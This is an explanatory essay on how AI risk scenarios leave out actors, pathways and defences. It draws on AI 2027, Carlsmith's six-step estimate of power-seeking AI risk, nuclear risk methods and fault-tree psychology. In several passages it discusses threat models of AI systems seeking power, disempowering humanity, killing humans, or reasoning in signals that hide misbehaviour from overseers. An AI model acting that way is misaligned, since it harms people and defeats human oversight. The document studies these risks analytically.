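# Omissions and excluded actors in AI risk scenario analysis

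## What an AI risk scenario is and how it comes to leave things out

An AI risk scenario describes, step by step, how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might come to do great harm. For example, a company builds a system, rivals and governments react, and the situation gets progressively worse. Policymakers, AI companies and research institutes use scenarios to decide which dangers to prepare for. Every scenario follows some companies, countries and technologies closely and leaves others in the background or out altogether, sometimes for a stated reason and sometimes because its writers did not notice the omission. Anyone who relies on a scenario therefore has reason to ask what is missing, how it came to be left out, and whether the conclusion would still hold if it were included.

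Broadly, a scenario is a described course of events that people use to think about a possible future, with or without a probability. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, defines it more technically as a combination of "strategic parameters", each set to one value. These parameters are the uncertain features of the world on which a sensible AI policy depends, such as when human-level AI arrives or how hard it is to make safe. Many authors add a story to the combination. A threat scenario is narrower and names who or what causes a harm, by what steps and with which capabilities. "A foreign intelligence service copies a company's best model with the help of an insider" could begin a threat scenario, but "AI could destabilise the world" is too vague because it gives no steps or capabilities.

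A scenario set is a group of scenarios that together should cover a range of futures. One example is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It considers whether AI progress will be fast or gradual and whether one actor or several will lead it. It presents five core scenarios with two endings each, which gives the reader ten futures to compare.

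An omission is an actor, technology, defence, assumption or pathway (a distinct route from present conditions to a harm) that is relevant to the outcome but absent from the scenario. Without the requirement of relevance, every text would have infinitely many omissions and the term would be useless. If the authors state that they left something out, with or without giving a reason, the omission is a declared exclusion. Otherwise it is an undeclared omission, whether or not the authors knew about it.

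### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, while a scenario writer works out how it could happen and what would follow. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) describe this in *The Rise of the Futurists* as the contrast between probabilistic and "possibilistic" thinking, a term they take from the sociologist Lee Clarke. In the probabilistic approach, analysts list scenarios, estimate the probability and impact of each, and rank the available choices. This approach fails when nobody can estimate the probabilities, or when analysts round a small one down to zero. In possibilistic thinking, analysts set probabilities aside and concentrate on impacts.

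The case for using scenarios is fairly strong for AI. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases, and Convergence Analysis points out that there are no past cases of a civilisation building machines more capable than itself. The group also cites a long tournament on existential risk in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, debated for months without converging on AI. It still sees a role for forecasting. Scenarios help to find the questions worth forecasting, and when a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, forecasters have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

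In practice the two run together, as the best-known AI scenarios show.

### Five influential texts

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner gives his own view of the coming decade. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and when Axios published *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he was running an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). His 165 pages of essays follow the trends in AI from GPT-4 to AGI, which he considers plausible by 2027, and then discuss a national effort he calls "The Project" and the rivalry between states.

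The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote its content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The scenario follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI systems take over AI research. It then splits into two endings. According to Inference Magazine's review, the company either races on and an AI kills all humans, or it slows down and power gathers around those who own or control the AI.

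*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes its argument in six claims, without dates or characters. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need human work and participation. If AI replaces people in all three, humans could gradually and permanently lose influence, even without a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI plotting to seize power. The paper contrasts this hypothesis with the abrupt takeovers that most AI risk scenarios portray.

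*Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the format of *AI 2027* to tell a story of Europe's decline. It was written by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, and follows two fictional characters from January 2025 to March 2031. In the last year of the story, the US government demands control of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines and Europe's only remaining source of strong leverage.

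AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a plan written as a story. It has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Convergence Analysis would call this a theory of victory, a description of how the world avoids catastrophe.

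AI risk scenarios differ widely in what they claim to offer. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and offers a best guess. *Europe 2031* aims to be plausible enough to take seriously and says it is not a prediction. *AI 2040* is presented as a recommendation. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it. These differences affect which omissions are serious. A single best guess can reasonably leave out an unlikely event, but a set of scenarios meant to cover the range of futures should include it, and a plan should address likely obstacles.

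### Where things drop out

Scenario building goes through roughly six stages, and something can fall away at each.

An AI risk scenario begins with a question and a time span, and both can leave things out. *Europe 2031* asks about European sovereignty and acknowledges that it only touches on other aspects of the transition, some of them arguably more pressing. Omissions caused by the time span are harder to notice. If an author asks how AI could take control by 2030, the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never come up, because it takes longer than the period the scenario covers.

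The next step is to choose the driving forces, the developments that push events one way or another. The Centre for Future Generations has published an unusually full record of this step. Its team listed 25 parameters and kept nine, looking for ones that would change major decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash against AI as too far "upstream", a cause that works through the other parameters, and job loss as too far "downstream", a consequence of them. A dropped factor can still appear in a scenario, but nobody varies it systematically after this step. For example, the team dropped a Chinese move on Taiwan, yet one of the ten endings includes an invasion of Taiwan.

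The team then treated the nine parameters as yes-or-no questions, which still allowed 512 combinations, and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One discarded combination had powerful open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) without large-scale misuse. The team dropped it because it considered the misuse cases more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought the combination unlikely. Leaving out a combination can matter even when each of its parts appears in other scenarios. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would rather have AGI in twenty years than in five, but who might prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turned out to be easy. An analyst who never considers the arrival date and the difficulty of safety together will miss this change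 in preference.

Scenario writers then choose the actors. The leading American company in *AI 2027* is fictional, because the AI Futures Project did not want to single out a real one, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. Focusing on one company lets the scenario show in detail how its managers, safety researchers and government overseers deal with one another, but leaves less room for differences among developers. A rival that has a different attitude to safety or gives its models away, for example, has little chance to change the plot.

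A written scenario can follow only one course of events at a time. The first draft of *AI 2027* was written period by period up to an ending, then discarded, and its writers started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They explored many other branches and published two endings.

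Even a single branch hides much uncertainty. Inference Magazine notes that one of the scenario's authors gave an 80% interval of two weeks to 18 months for how long AI would need to acquire a particular skill. A dated narrative reduces that range to one date. The authors do mention some alternatives. In the story, AI models come to reason in internal signals that people cannot read, but the authors acknowledge in a side note that the first AIs to automate AI research may still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misbehaviour much easier to spot and the whole story more optimistic.

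At publication, authors and editors decide what goes into the main text, what goes into a supplement, and what is left out. Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of *AI 2040* but is not a named co-author, gives two examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The team moved the division of outer space into an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. The main text also leaves out a reason to limit the slowdown, which is that the longer the world waits for safer AI, the longer it stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent. This consideration bears directly on the plan's central number, although Alexander thinks it would still allow a delay of decades.

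The last stage is use, when readers overlook some of what the authors included. Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers who receive several scenarios often anchor on one and effectively ignore the rest. Readers also miss qualifications. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* to clarify that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

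Reuse can narrow a scenario further. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains that the tabletop exercise the organisation offers to others opens in April 2027, with an American company ahead and China in possession of that company's stolen model. AI Futures Project chose that moment because it is the last one in its story that feels close to a robust prediction. Players can do what they like from then on, but they cannot question how the world got there.

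### Four origins of omission

The same gap can arise in different ways, and it helps to know which, because the remedy differs.

Some omissions come from a stated limit on scope. Kulveit and colleagues cover only the economy, culture and states, and say that similar arguments could apply to research or law. *Europe 2031* calls its narrow focus on sovereignty "deliberate" and argues that a Europe without leverage could not reduce the other risks anyway. Readers may disagree with such a choice, but they know to look elsewhere for the rest.

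Other omissions come from simplifying a scenario to shorten it or to help the story. *AI 2027* uses a single fictional company, and the Centre for Future Generations limited itself to ten scenarios so as not to overwhelm its readers. In *AI 2040*, the step to superintelligence comes soon after people hand some powers of government to AI systems in 2040. Astral Codex Ten attributes this timing to narrative flow, and says that if the AIs of that time wanted until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should let them have it. Without that comment, readers could easily mistake the year in the title for a deadline.

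Unnoticed omissions are harder to document, since authors cannot list what did not occur to them. They become visible when other people point them out or events reveal them. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that a state-backed AI arms race would end in acute conflict. It wrote a second ending after its outside experts suggested that countries might settle into a long, measured rivalry instead. It revised another ending to show AI development spread across more countries after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models.

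Reviewers have blind spots too. The centre excluded people with direct industry affiliations from its group of 20 experts to keep commercial interests out, and it acknowledges that some perspectives may still be underrepresented. The AI Futures Project has tried paying people $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for writing a good alternative scenario.

Finally, authors may withhold details that could help an attacker. Someone writing a threat scenario about biological weapons might say that a small group used an AI model to produce a pathogen, but leave out which pathogen and which laboratory steps. Outsiders then cannot check whether the plan would work, and the withheld steps may be the ones that would fail. How much to withhold is a matter of judgement. *AI 2027* describes the theft of a model in some technical detail, down to the number of servers involved.

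It can be hard for readers to tell why a scenario leaves something out. If it doesn't mention a criminal group with its own copy of a powerful model, for example, the authors may have overlooked the group, cut it for length or withheld it for security reasons. Readers can be sure only if the authors state that they left something out. Authors who withhold details can still say that something is missing without saying what.

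### Why some omission is unavoidable

Even a careful scenario cannot be complete. The future can branch at every decision, and Montgomery and Nelson describe the resulting difficulty as one of selection, since someone has to pick the important trajectories from infinitely many. Even a short list of parameters yields more combinations than anyone can write up or read. Scenarios are also limited to what their authors know at the time of writing. The Centre for Future Generations finished its text in April 2025 and warned that one or two months of AI development could change its projections substantially.

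A scenario that said only that AI might somehow cause a catastrophe would leave out no particular pathway, but it wouldn't help anyone make a decision. *AI 2027* defends its concreteness on this ground. It reports that having to specify what each party does next revealed questions and connections that had been missed, and that a concrete scenario gives critics something definite to dispute. Being specific also means excluding alternatives, so a list of what a scenario omits proves little. A critic has to show that including a particular missing element would change the outcome or a decision that someone bases on it.

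## How an omission changes a risk estimate

The surest way to find out whether a missing element matters is to add it and recalculate. This works only if the estimate lists each actor, pathway and defence separately. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants developed such estimates long before anyone wrote AI risk scenarios, and they too had to answer critics who said their lists of possible accidents were incomplete.

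### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a "triplet" of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

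Each scenario on the list is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst would count the same accident twice. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. By that rule, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths would be the same risk as ten certain deaths. An omission can therefore matter even when it hardly changes the overall probability of harm, because the missing scenario may be very unlikely but have the worst outcome.

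Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of reactor accidents, argued that any written list of scenarios is finite while the true list is infinite, so the real danger may lie in something nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this argument but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the list of risks for every alternative is also incomplete. They propose adding a catch-all category called "other" as line N + 1 of a list of N scenarios and giving it its own probability. The TU Delft textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this method.

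The extra line makes the list logically complete, but analysts still have to assign it a number. Kaplan and Garrick do this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their evidence is that no unlisted accident has happened so far, since analysts would have added it to the list. Suppose an analyst thinks that such accidents happen either once in 100 years of reactor operation or once in 10,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. The chance of getting through 300 years of operation without one is 5% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower rate. After 300 years without such an accident, the analyst should therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 5%.

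This calculation is much less useful for AI catastrophes. Reactors of similar design run for decades, but AI systems change from year to year, and a decade without a catastrophe from weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. So the number in the "other" line depends mostly on judgement, which is one reason psychologists have run experiments on how people fill it in.

### Completeness uncertainty

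Nuclear regulators call the uncertainty caused by omissions from a risk model "completeness uncertainty". *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains the term for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a model that combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and human operators to estimate risks such as how often a reactor core will be damaged.

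A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is subject to three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty arises when analysts don't know a value exactly, such as how often a valve fails. Model uncertainty arises when they disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave after the pump loses cooling. Completeness uncertainty arises from contributors to the risk that the model leaves out. An analyst can put sound error bars on every number in a PRA and still miss the true risk, because the error bars cover only what the model contains.

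Some of these gaps are known. A plant's analysts may not have studied earthquakes, or may have skipped accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down. They may lack a method or the money, or believe that the contribution to risk is negligible. Specialists also disagree about how to model ageing equipment and organisational problems, so PRAs typically leave both out. Other gaps are unknown because nobody has recognised the phenomenon.

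For a known gap in a model, Drouin and colleagues recommend either extending the model or carrying out a bounding analysis, in which analysts give the missing item a deliberately pessimistic value and check whether it could matter. Analysts can do neither for a danger that nobody has recognised, so engineers rely on safety margins, monitor the plant and correct problems as they appear.

### Which way the error runs

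A risk estimate is too low if it omits a pathway to harm, and too high if it omits a defence or a precondition for the harm. One of the gaps that Drouin and colleagues list makes the estimate too high. Some PRAs do not count the main feedwater system, which supplies the water that carries heat away, as a defence when they model certain disturbances. The plants they model are probably somewhat safer than the estimates suggest.

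An invented example shows the sizes involved. Suppose that an AI catastrophe could come about in three independent ways within a decade. A developer could lose control of a system (3%), a group could misuse a model (4%), or two states could stumble into a war over AI (2%). Suppose also that monitoring prevents half of the losses of control, which leaves 1.5% for that pathway. The analyst cannot simply add the three figures, since more than one of the events could happen. Instead, the analyst multiplies the chances of avoiding each one and subtracts the result from 1:

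1 − (0.985 × 0.96 × 0.98) = 0.0733, or 7.33%

| What the analyst leaves out | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.33% | none |
| The misuse pathway | 3.47% | 3.86 points too low |
| Monitoring | 8.74% | 1.41 points too high |
| Both | 4.94% | 2.39 points too low |

An analyst who omits both misuse and monitoring gets a more accurate estimate than one who omits only misuse, because leaving out the defence partly offsets leaving out the pathway. Correcting one omission at a time can therefore make an estimate worse. If a reviewer correctly restores monitoring but not misuse, the estimate falls from 4.94% to 3.47%, which is further from the true value. The same can happen when a critic looks only for neglected dangers or only for neglected safeguards. Omissions can also change which measure looks most worthwhile, even when they barely change the total.

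A bounding analysis can show whether an omission matters to a decision. In this example, suppose the analyst knows that misuse is missing and cannot estimate its risk, but can defend an upper limit of 5%. The total risk then lies between 3.47% and 8.30%. The omission would not affect the decision of a government that acts only on risks above 10%, but a government that acts at 5% would need someone to study misuse before it could decide.

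Omitting a link between pathways can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose that war over AI could break out only after a catastrophic misuse. The 2% for war would already be included in the 4% for misuse, and the total would drop from 7.33% to 5.44%. Suppose instead that repeated failures of control, most of them harmless, weaken the institutions that guard against misuse and raise its probability from 4% to 6%. The total would rise to about 9.3%.

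Links between safeguards are especially easy to overlook. If a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if a single fault disables both. Drouin and colleagues also warn analysts to allow for shared uncertainty when they use the same data to estimate several failure rates. Suppose two identical safeguards fail independently at the same unknown rate, which is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Each still has a 10% chance of failing on average, but the chance that both fail rises to 1.81%, because if one has the higher failure rate, so does the other.

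### When an estimate is very low

So far the analyst knew what to put back. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility of an error that nobody has found. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report provides, they point out, is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

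P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the report's figure, the probability of the catastrophe X if the report's argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of X if the argument has a serious flaw. Suppose a report that looks very solid puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The second half of the formula, P(X|not A)P(not A), is then one in a million, and the first half adds almost nothing. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report.

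The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts in which staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depended on it.

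According to "Probing the Improbable", a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model, and correct calculations. Most omissions are faults in the model. In the paper's example of an asteroid that may hit the Earth, an astronomer can use the right theory of gravity, make no arithmetic errors, and still get the wrong answer by leaving out the pull of another planet.

Particle physics provides an extreme example. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable. The figure can still be good evidence that the collider is safe, but its strength as evidence depends on the quality of the argument behind it rather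 than on how small the number is.

When a risk estimate is almost zero, there is hardly any room below it, so practically any error will have hidden some risk. Ord and colleagues agree that for risks in general, more uncertainty could just as well mean less risk. They also argue that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the danger of error, because both would have to fail. This is their reply to the worry that no analysis could ever be good enough, since every argument might be flawed. An analyst's own "other" line gives much weaker protection, because the analyst fills it in with the same blind spots that affected the rest of the list.

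An unknown flaw matters less when the estimate is moderate, and it can raise or lower the figure. Suppose an analyst arrives at 5% and has a 20% chance of having misunderstood the problem. If the true risk in that case is 15%, the overall figure rises to 7%. If it is 1%, the figure falls to 4.2%. The formula can't be used to determine which is right, so critics have to argue about what went into the estimate.

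### The dispute over Carlsmith's chain

A well-known estimate of AI risk started at this level. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. He considers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

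Two reviewers worked through the same steps. They were Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and Eli Lifland, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% | 65% |
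| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% |
| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 69% | about 30% |

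Carlsmith published his tentative figures in April 2021. He writes that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The numbers are old, but people still estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, and the objections apply to any estimate made this way.

One objection is that the chain leaves out other routes to the same end, so a catastrophe can happen even if one of the six statements is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith concedes this and calls his result a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the steps. He does not count other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using obedient AI systems to do terrible things.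 Lifland puts the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%, compared with 30% for the six steps alone.

Soares thinks the format also lowers the estimates. Most people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. If they give each step about 50%, six steps yield about 1 in 64 and three yield about 1 in 8, whatever the subject. He calls this the "multi-stage fallacy". People may also fail to allow for the causes that the steps share. If the world has reached the fourth step, something is probably driving events in that direction, so the fifth should look much more likely than it did at the start.

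Lifland adds that a chain can hide the number of actors. It leads readers to ask whether a particular AI system will take power, but safety requires that nobody ever deploys one that does. If each of 20 hypothetical developers independently had a 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance of at least one doing so would be 64%.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some claims do require many things to go right, or wrong. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is correct to multiply the probabilities of the parts. The argument should be divided where it naturally divides, with any shared cause treated as its own step. Carlsmith doubts that his six steps miss much, because almost any AI takeover scenario includes enormous damage and the loss of human power. He does not expect the scenarios they miss to make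 up anything close to half of the risk.

The reviewers' numbers largely support him on this narrower point. Lifland's total for the six steps is 25 points above Carlsmith's, while the routes outside them add only 5 to 10 points, so most of the disagreement is about how likely the listed steps are. The format could still be at fault, because Soares's complaint is that it lowers the figures for those steps. Carlsmith reworked the argument into three steps and again got about 5%, but this is a weak test because he deliberately kept his answers consistent.

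Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps already allow for corrections: people might notice early failures, withdraw dangerous systems, pass laws or use safer AI for defence. This answers the opposite objection, that the chain leaves out such responses and its result is therefore too high. He gives the fourth step a 35% chance of failing partly because he expects "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people to the danger, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The 60% chance that the fifth step fails includes the possibility that the world responds effectively after the damage. A critic who halved the 5% to allow for society's response would therefore count the same defence twice. To lower the estimate, the critic would have to name a defence that Carlsmith did not consider, or show that he underrated one that he did.

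Soares thinks Carlsmith overrated warning shots. He expects AI systems to pass quickly from doing limited damage to being able to kill everyone, which would leave little time for a warning shot. He also doubts that people would learn from one, since the coronavirus pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but countered with the reactions to the far smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

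Soares suggests testing a chain for missing routes by also writing one for the opposite outcome. He supposes, for illustration only, that humanity survives to 2070 if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and competently (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that people might also survive without all three, which mirrors the objection to his own chain. The survival chain and his original 5% estimate for catastrophe together leave more than 70% of the probability unaccounted for. Anyone defending either number has to explain which outcome most of that remainder belongs to.

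## Why readers and experts overlook what is missing

Anyone could see the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's chains because both men had written down numbers. But nothing in a story marks the futures it leaves out, so readers have to think of them unaided. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, and their best-known experiment concerns a car that will not start.

### A diagram with branches missing

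A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that fails to start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each listed specific faults, such as corroded battery terminals. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems".

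The participants, who were college students, imagined 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start and estimated how many delays each branch had caused. One group saw the whole diagram. Two other groups saw versions with three branches removed, and the instructions warned them that the remaining categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". *Facts vs. Fears*, a later chapter by the same three psychologists (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the average answers.

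| Cause of the delay | Full diagram (93 people) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 people) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
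| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row adds the shares of the removed branches to the original 7.8%. A car with a faulty starter still fails to start when the diagram doesn't mention starters, so such failures belong under the "all other problems" branch. The first of the two groups with a shortened diagram gave that branch 14.0% when it should have received 46.8%.

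This group answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. If its members had forgotten those causes entirely and divided the 100 delays among the remaining branches in the original proportions, they would have given 43.2% to the battery and 12.8% to "all other problems". They actually gave 43.2% and 14.0%. The other group did a little better. Its members gave 22.7% to "all other problems", compared with the 16.7% that forgetting would have produced, but this was still far below 61.1%.

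The "correct" shares come from the people who saw the full diagram, and nobody compared them with garage records. The experiment therefore shows that people answer inconsistently when a list changes, but not which list gives more accurate answers.

In a second study, the psychologists found the same pattern. They also asked how likely a car was to fail to start at all, and people who had seen a shortened diagram gave lower estimates. This result matters more for risk estimates than the table does, because people had partly left the missing causes out of the total as well as the breakdown.

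Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch of the diagram into two made its causes seem more important. This had a larger effect than adding detail to the branches, which changed the answers only slightly.

### Mechanics did better, though not well

Professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience took the same test. The thirteen who saw the full diagram assigned 6.0% to "all other problems". The sixteen who saw the version without starting, ignition and mischief assigned it 21.5%, although the first group's answers implied it should have been 44.1%.

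The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students who saw the same shortened diagram moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, but these averages suggest a larger difference. The groups were small, so that difference is uncertain. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still did not correct fully for what was missing.

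Every week, mechanics see cars that won't start and find out what was wrong. Specialists in AI catastrophe get no such feedback, so their expertise probably protects them less from overlooking what is missing than the mechanics' expertise did.

Engineers have also left important causes out of real projects. Slovic and colleagues collected examples:

- The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems.
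- At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their electrical cables ran close together.
- Dams and levees made people feel safe enough to build on flood plains. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose.

In these cases the engineers knew the parts well but missed how one part affected another, or how people would respond to a safety measure. A list of components does not prompt anyone to think of such things, and neither does a list of AI companies or capabilities.

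Experts may also be too sure of what they do include. In one study that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. An official review of the Reactor Safety Study likewise concluded that the study's error bands were too narrow, by an unknown amount.

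### Why "all other problems" gets too little

The original explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When a diagram lists dead batteries but omits the starter, people think of batteries and have nothing to remind them of the starter.

Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, proposed that people also redraw the categories. The boundaries between types of car fault are vague, so someone who thinks of an electrical fault and finds no ignition branch on the page may count it under "battery". This person has remembered the fault but put it in an unexpected category.

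A third possibility is that people trust the diagram to show the main causes, and conclude that anything missing must be rare. If so, the experiment misled people who were reasoning well, since that would be a sensible inference from most diagrams.

To separate the three explanations, *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) varied how credible the story behind the diagram was. It also separately observed which causes people thought of, to distinguish a failure to think of a cause from uncertainty about where to put it.

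If people had only filed the missing causes under other headings, their estimate of how often cars fail to start should have stayed the same, but in the earlier results it fell. Trust in the diagram could explain that fall, but it fits the mechanics less well, since they could check the diagram against years of their own experience. Availability fits both results, although vague categories probably add to the distortion in the table.

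Fox and Clemen (2005) argue for another explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*: people start by dividing the probability evenly among the categories they see, then adjust too little. They start at about 14% for each of seven categories, or 25% for each of four. If this is right, the number of categories in a list of AI risks would influence people's answers before they had thought about the risks themselves.

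The explanations suggest different remedies for someone who publishes a scenario. Sharper definitions would help readers who put a cause in the wrong category. Declaring an exclusion, and saying that it is not a judgement about likelihood, would correct readers who trust the list too much. Neither step would do much for readers who do not think of the missing pathway, because they need to see it named.

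### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned findings of this kind into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). Ordinary probability theory deals with events, and an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler hold that people judge descriptions. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can call up for it. When a person compares description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

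P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main assumption concerns what happens when someone "unpacks" A, that is, replaces it with a list of separate parts A₁ and A₂ that cover exactly the same ground:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

When a general description is split into named parts, people find at least as much support for the parts together as for the general description, and usually more. One reason is that the list reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise have missed. Another is that mentioning a possibility explicitly gives it more weight, even with people who already knew about it.

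Suppose a reader assumes an AI catastrophe has happened and compares two explanations, "developers lost control of a system" and "something else". The first has a support of 3 and the second a support of 2, so the reader gives loss of control a probability of 60%. Someone then unpacks "something else" into misuse by a criminal group (2), a war between states (1) and a gradual loss of human influence (1). The alternatives now have a total support of 4, so the probability of loss of control falls to 3/7, or 43%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about any of these dangers.

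According to *Support Theory*, experiments show that unpacking a possibility raises its judged probability and unpacking its alternative lowers it, as predicted. When people judge only two possibilities, their answers add up to 100%. When they judge three or more separately, the total tends to exceed 100%. The distortion is larger when people state probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies, so the missing branches had a large effect even though that format should have reduced it.

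### How a detailed story gains credence

An AI scenario describes one future in great detail without spelling out the alternatives. Support theory therefore predicts that readers will overestimate the likelihood of that future and underestimate the likelihood of the others. Two other lines of research suggest the same.

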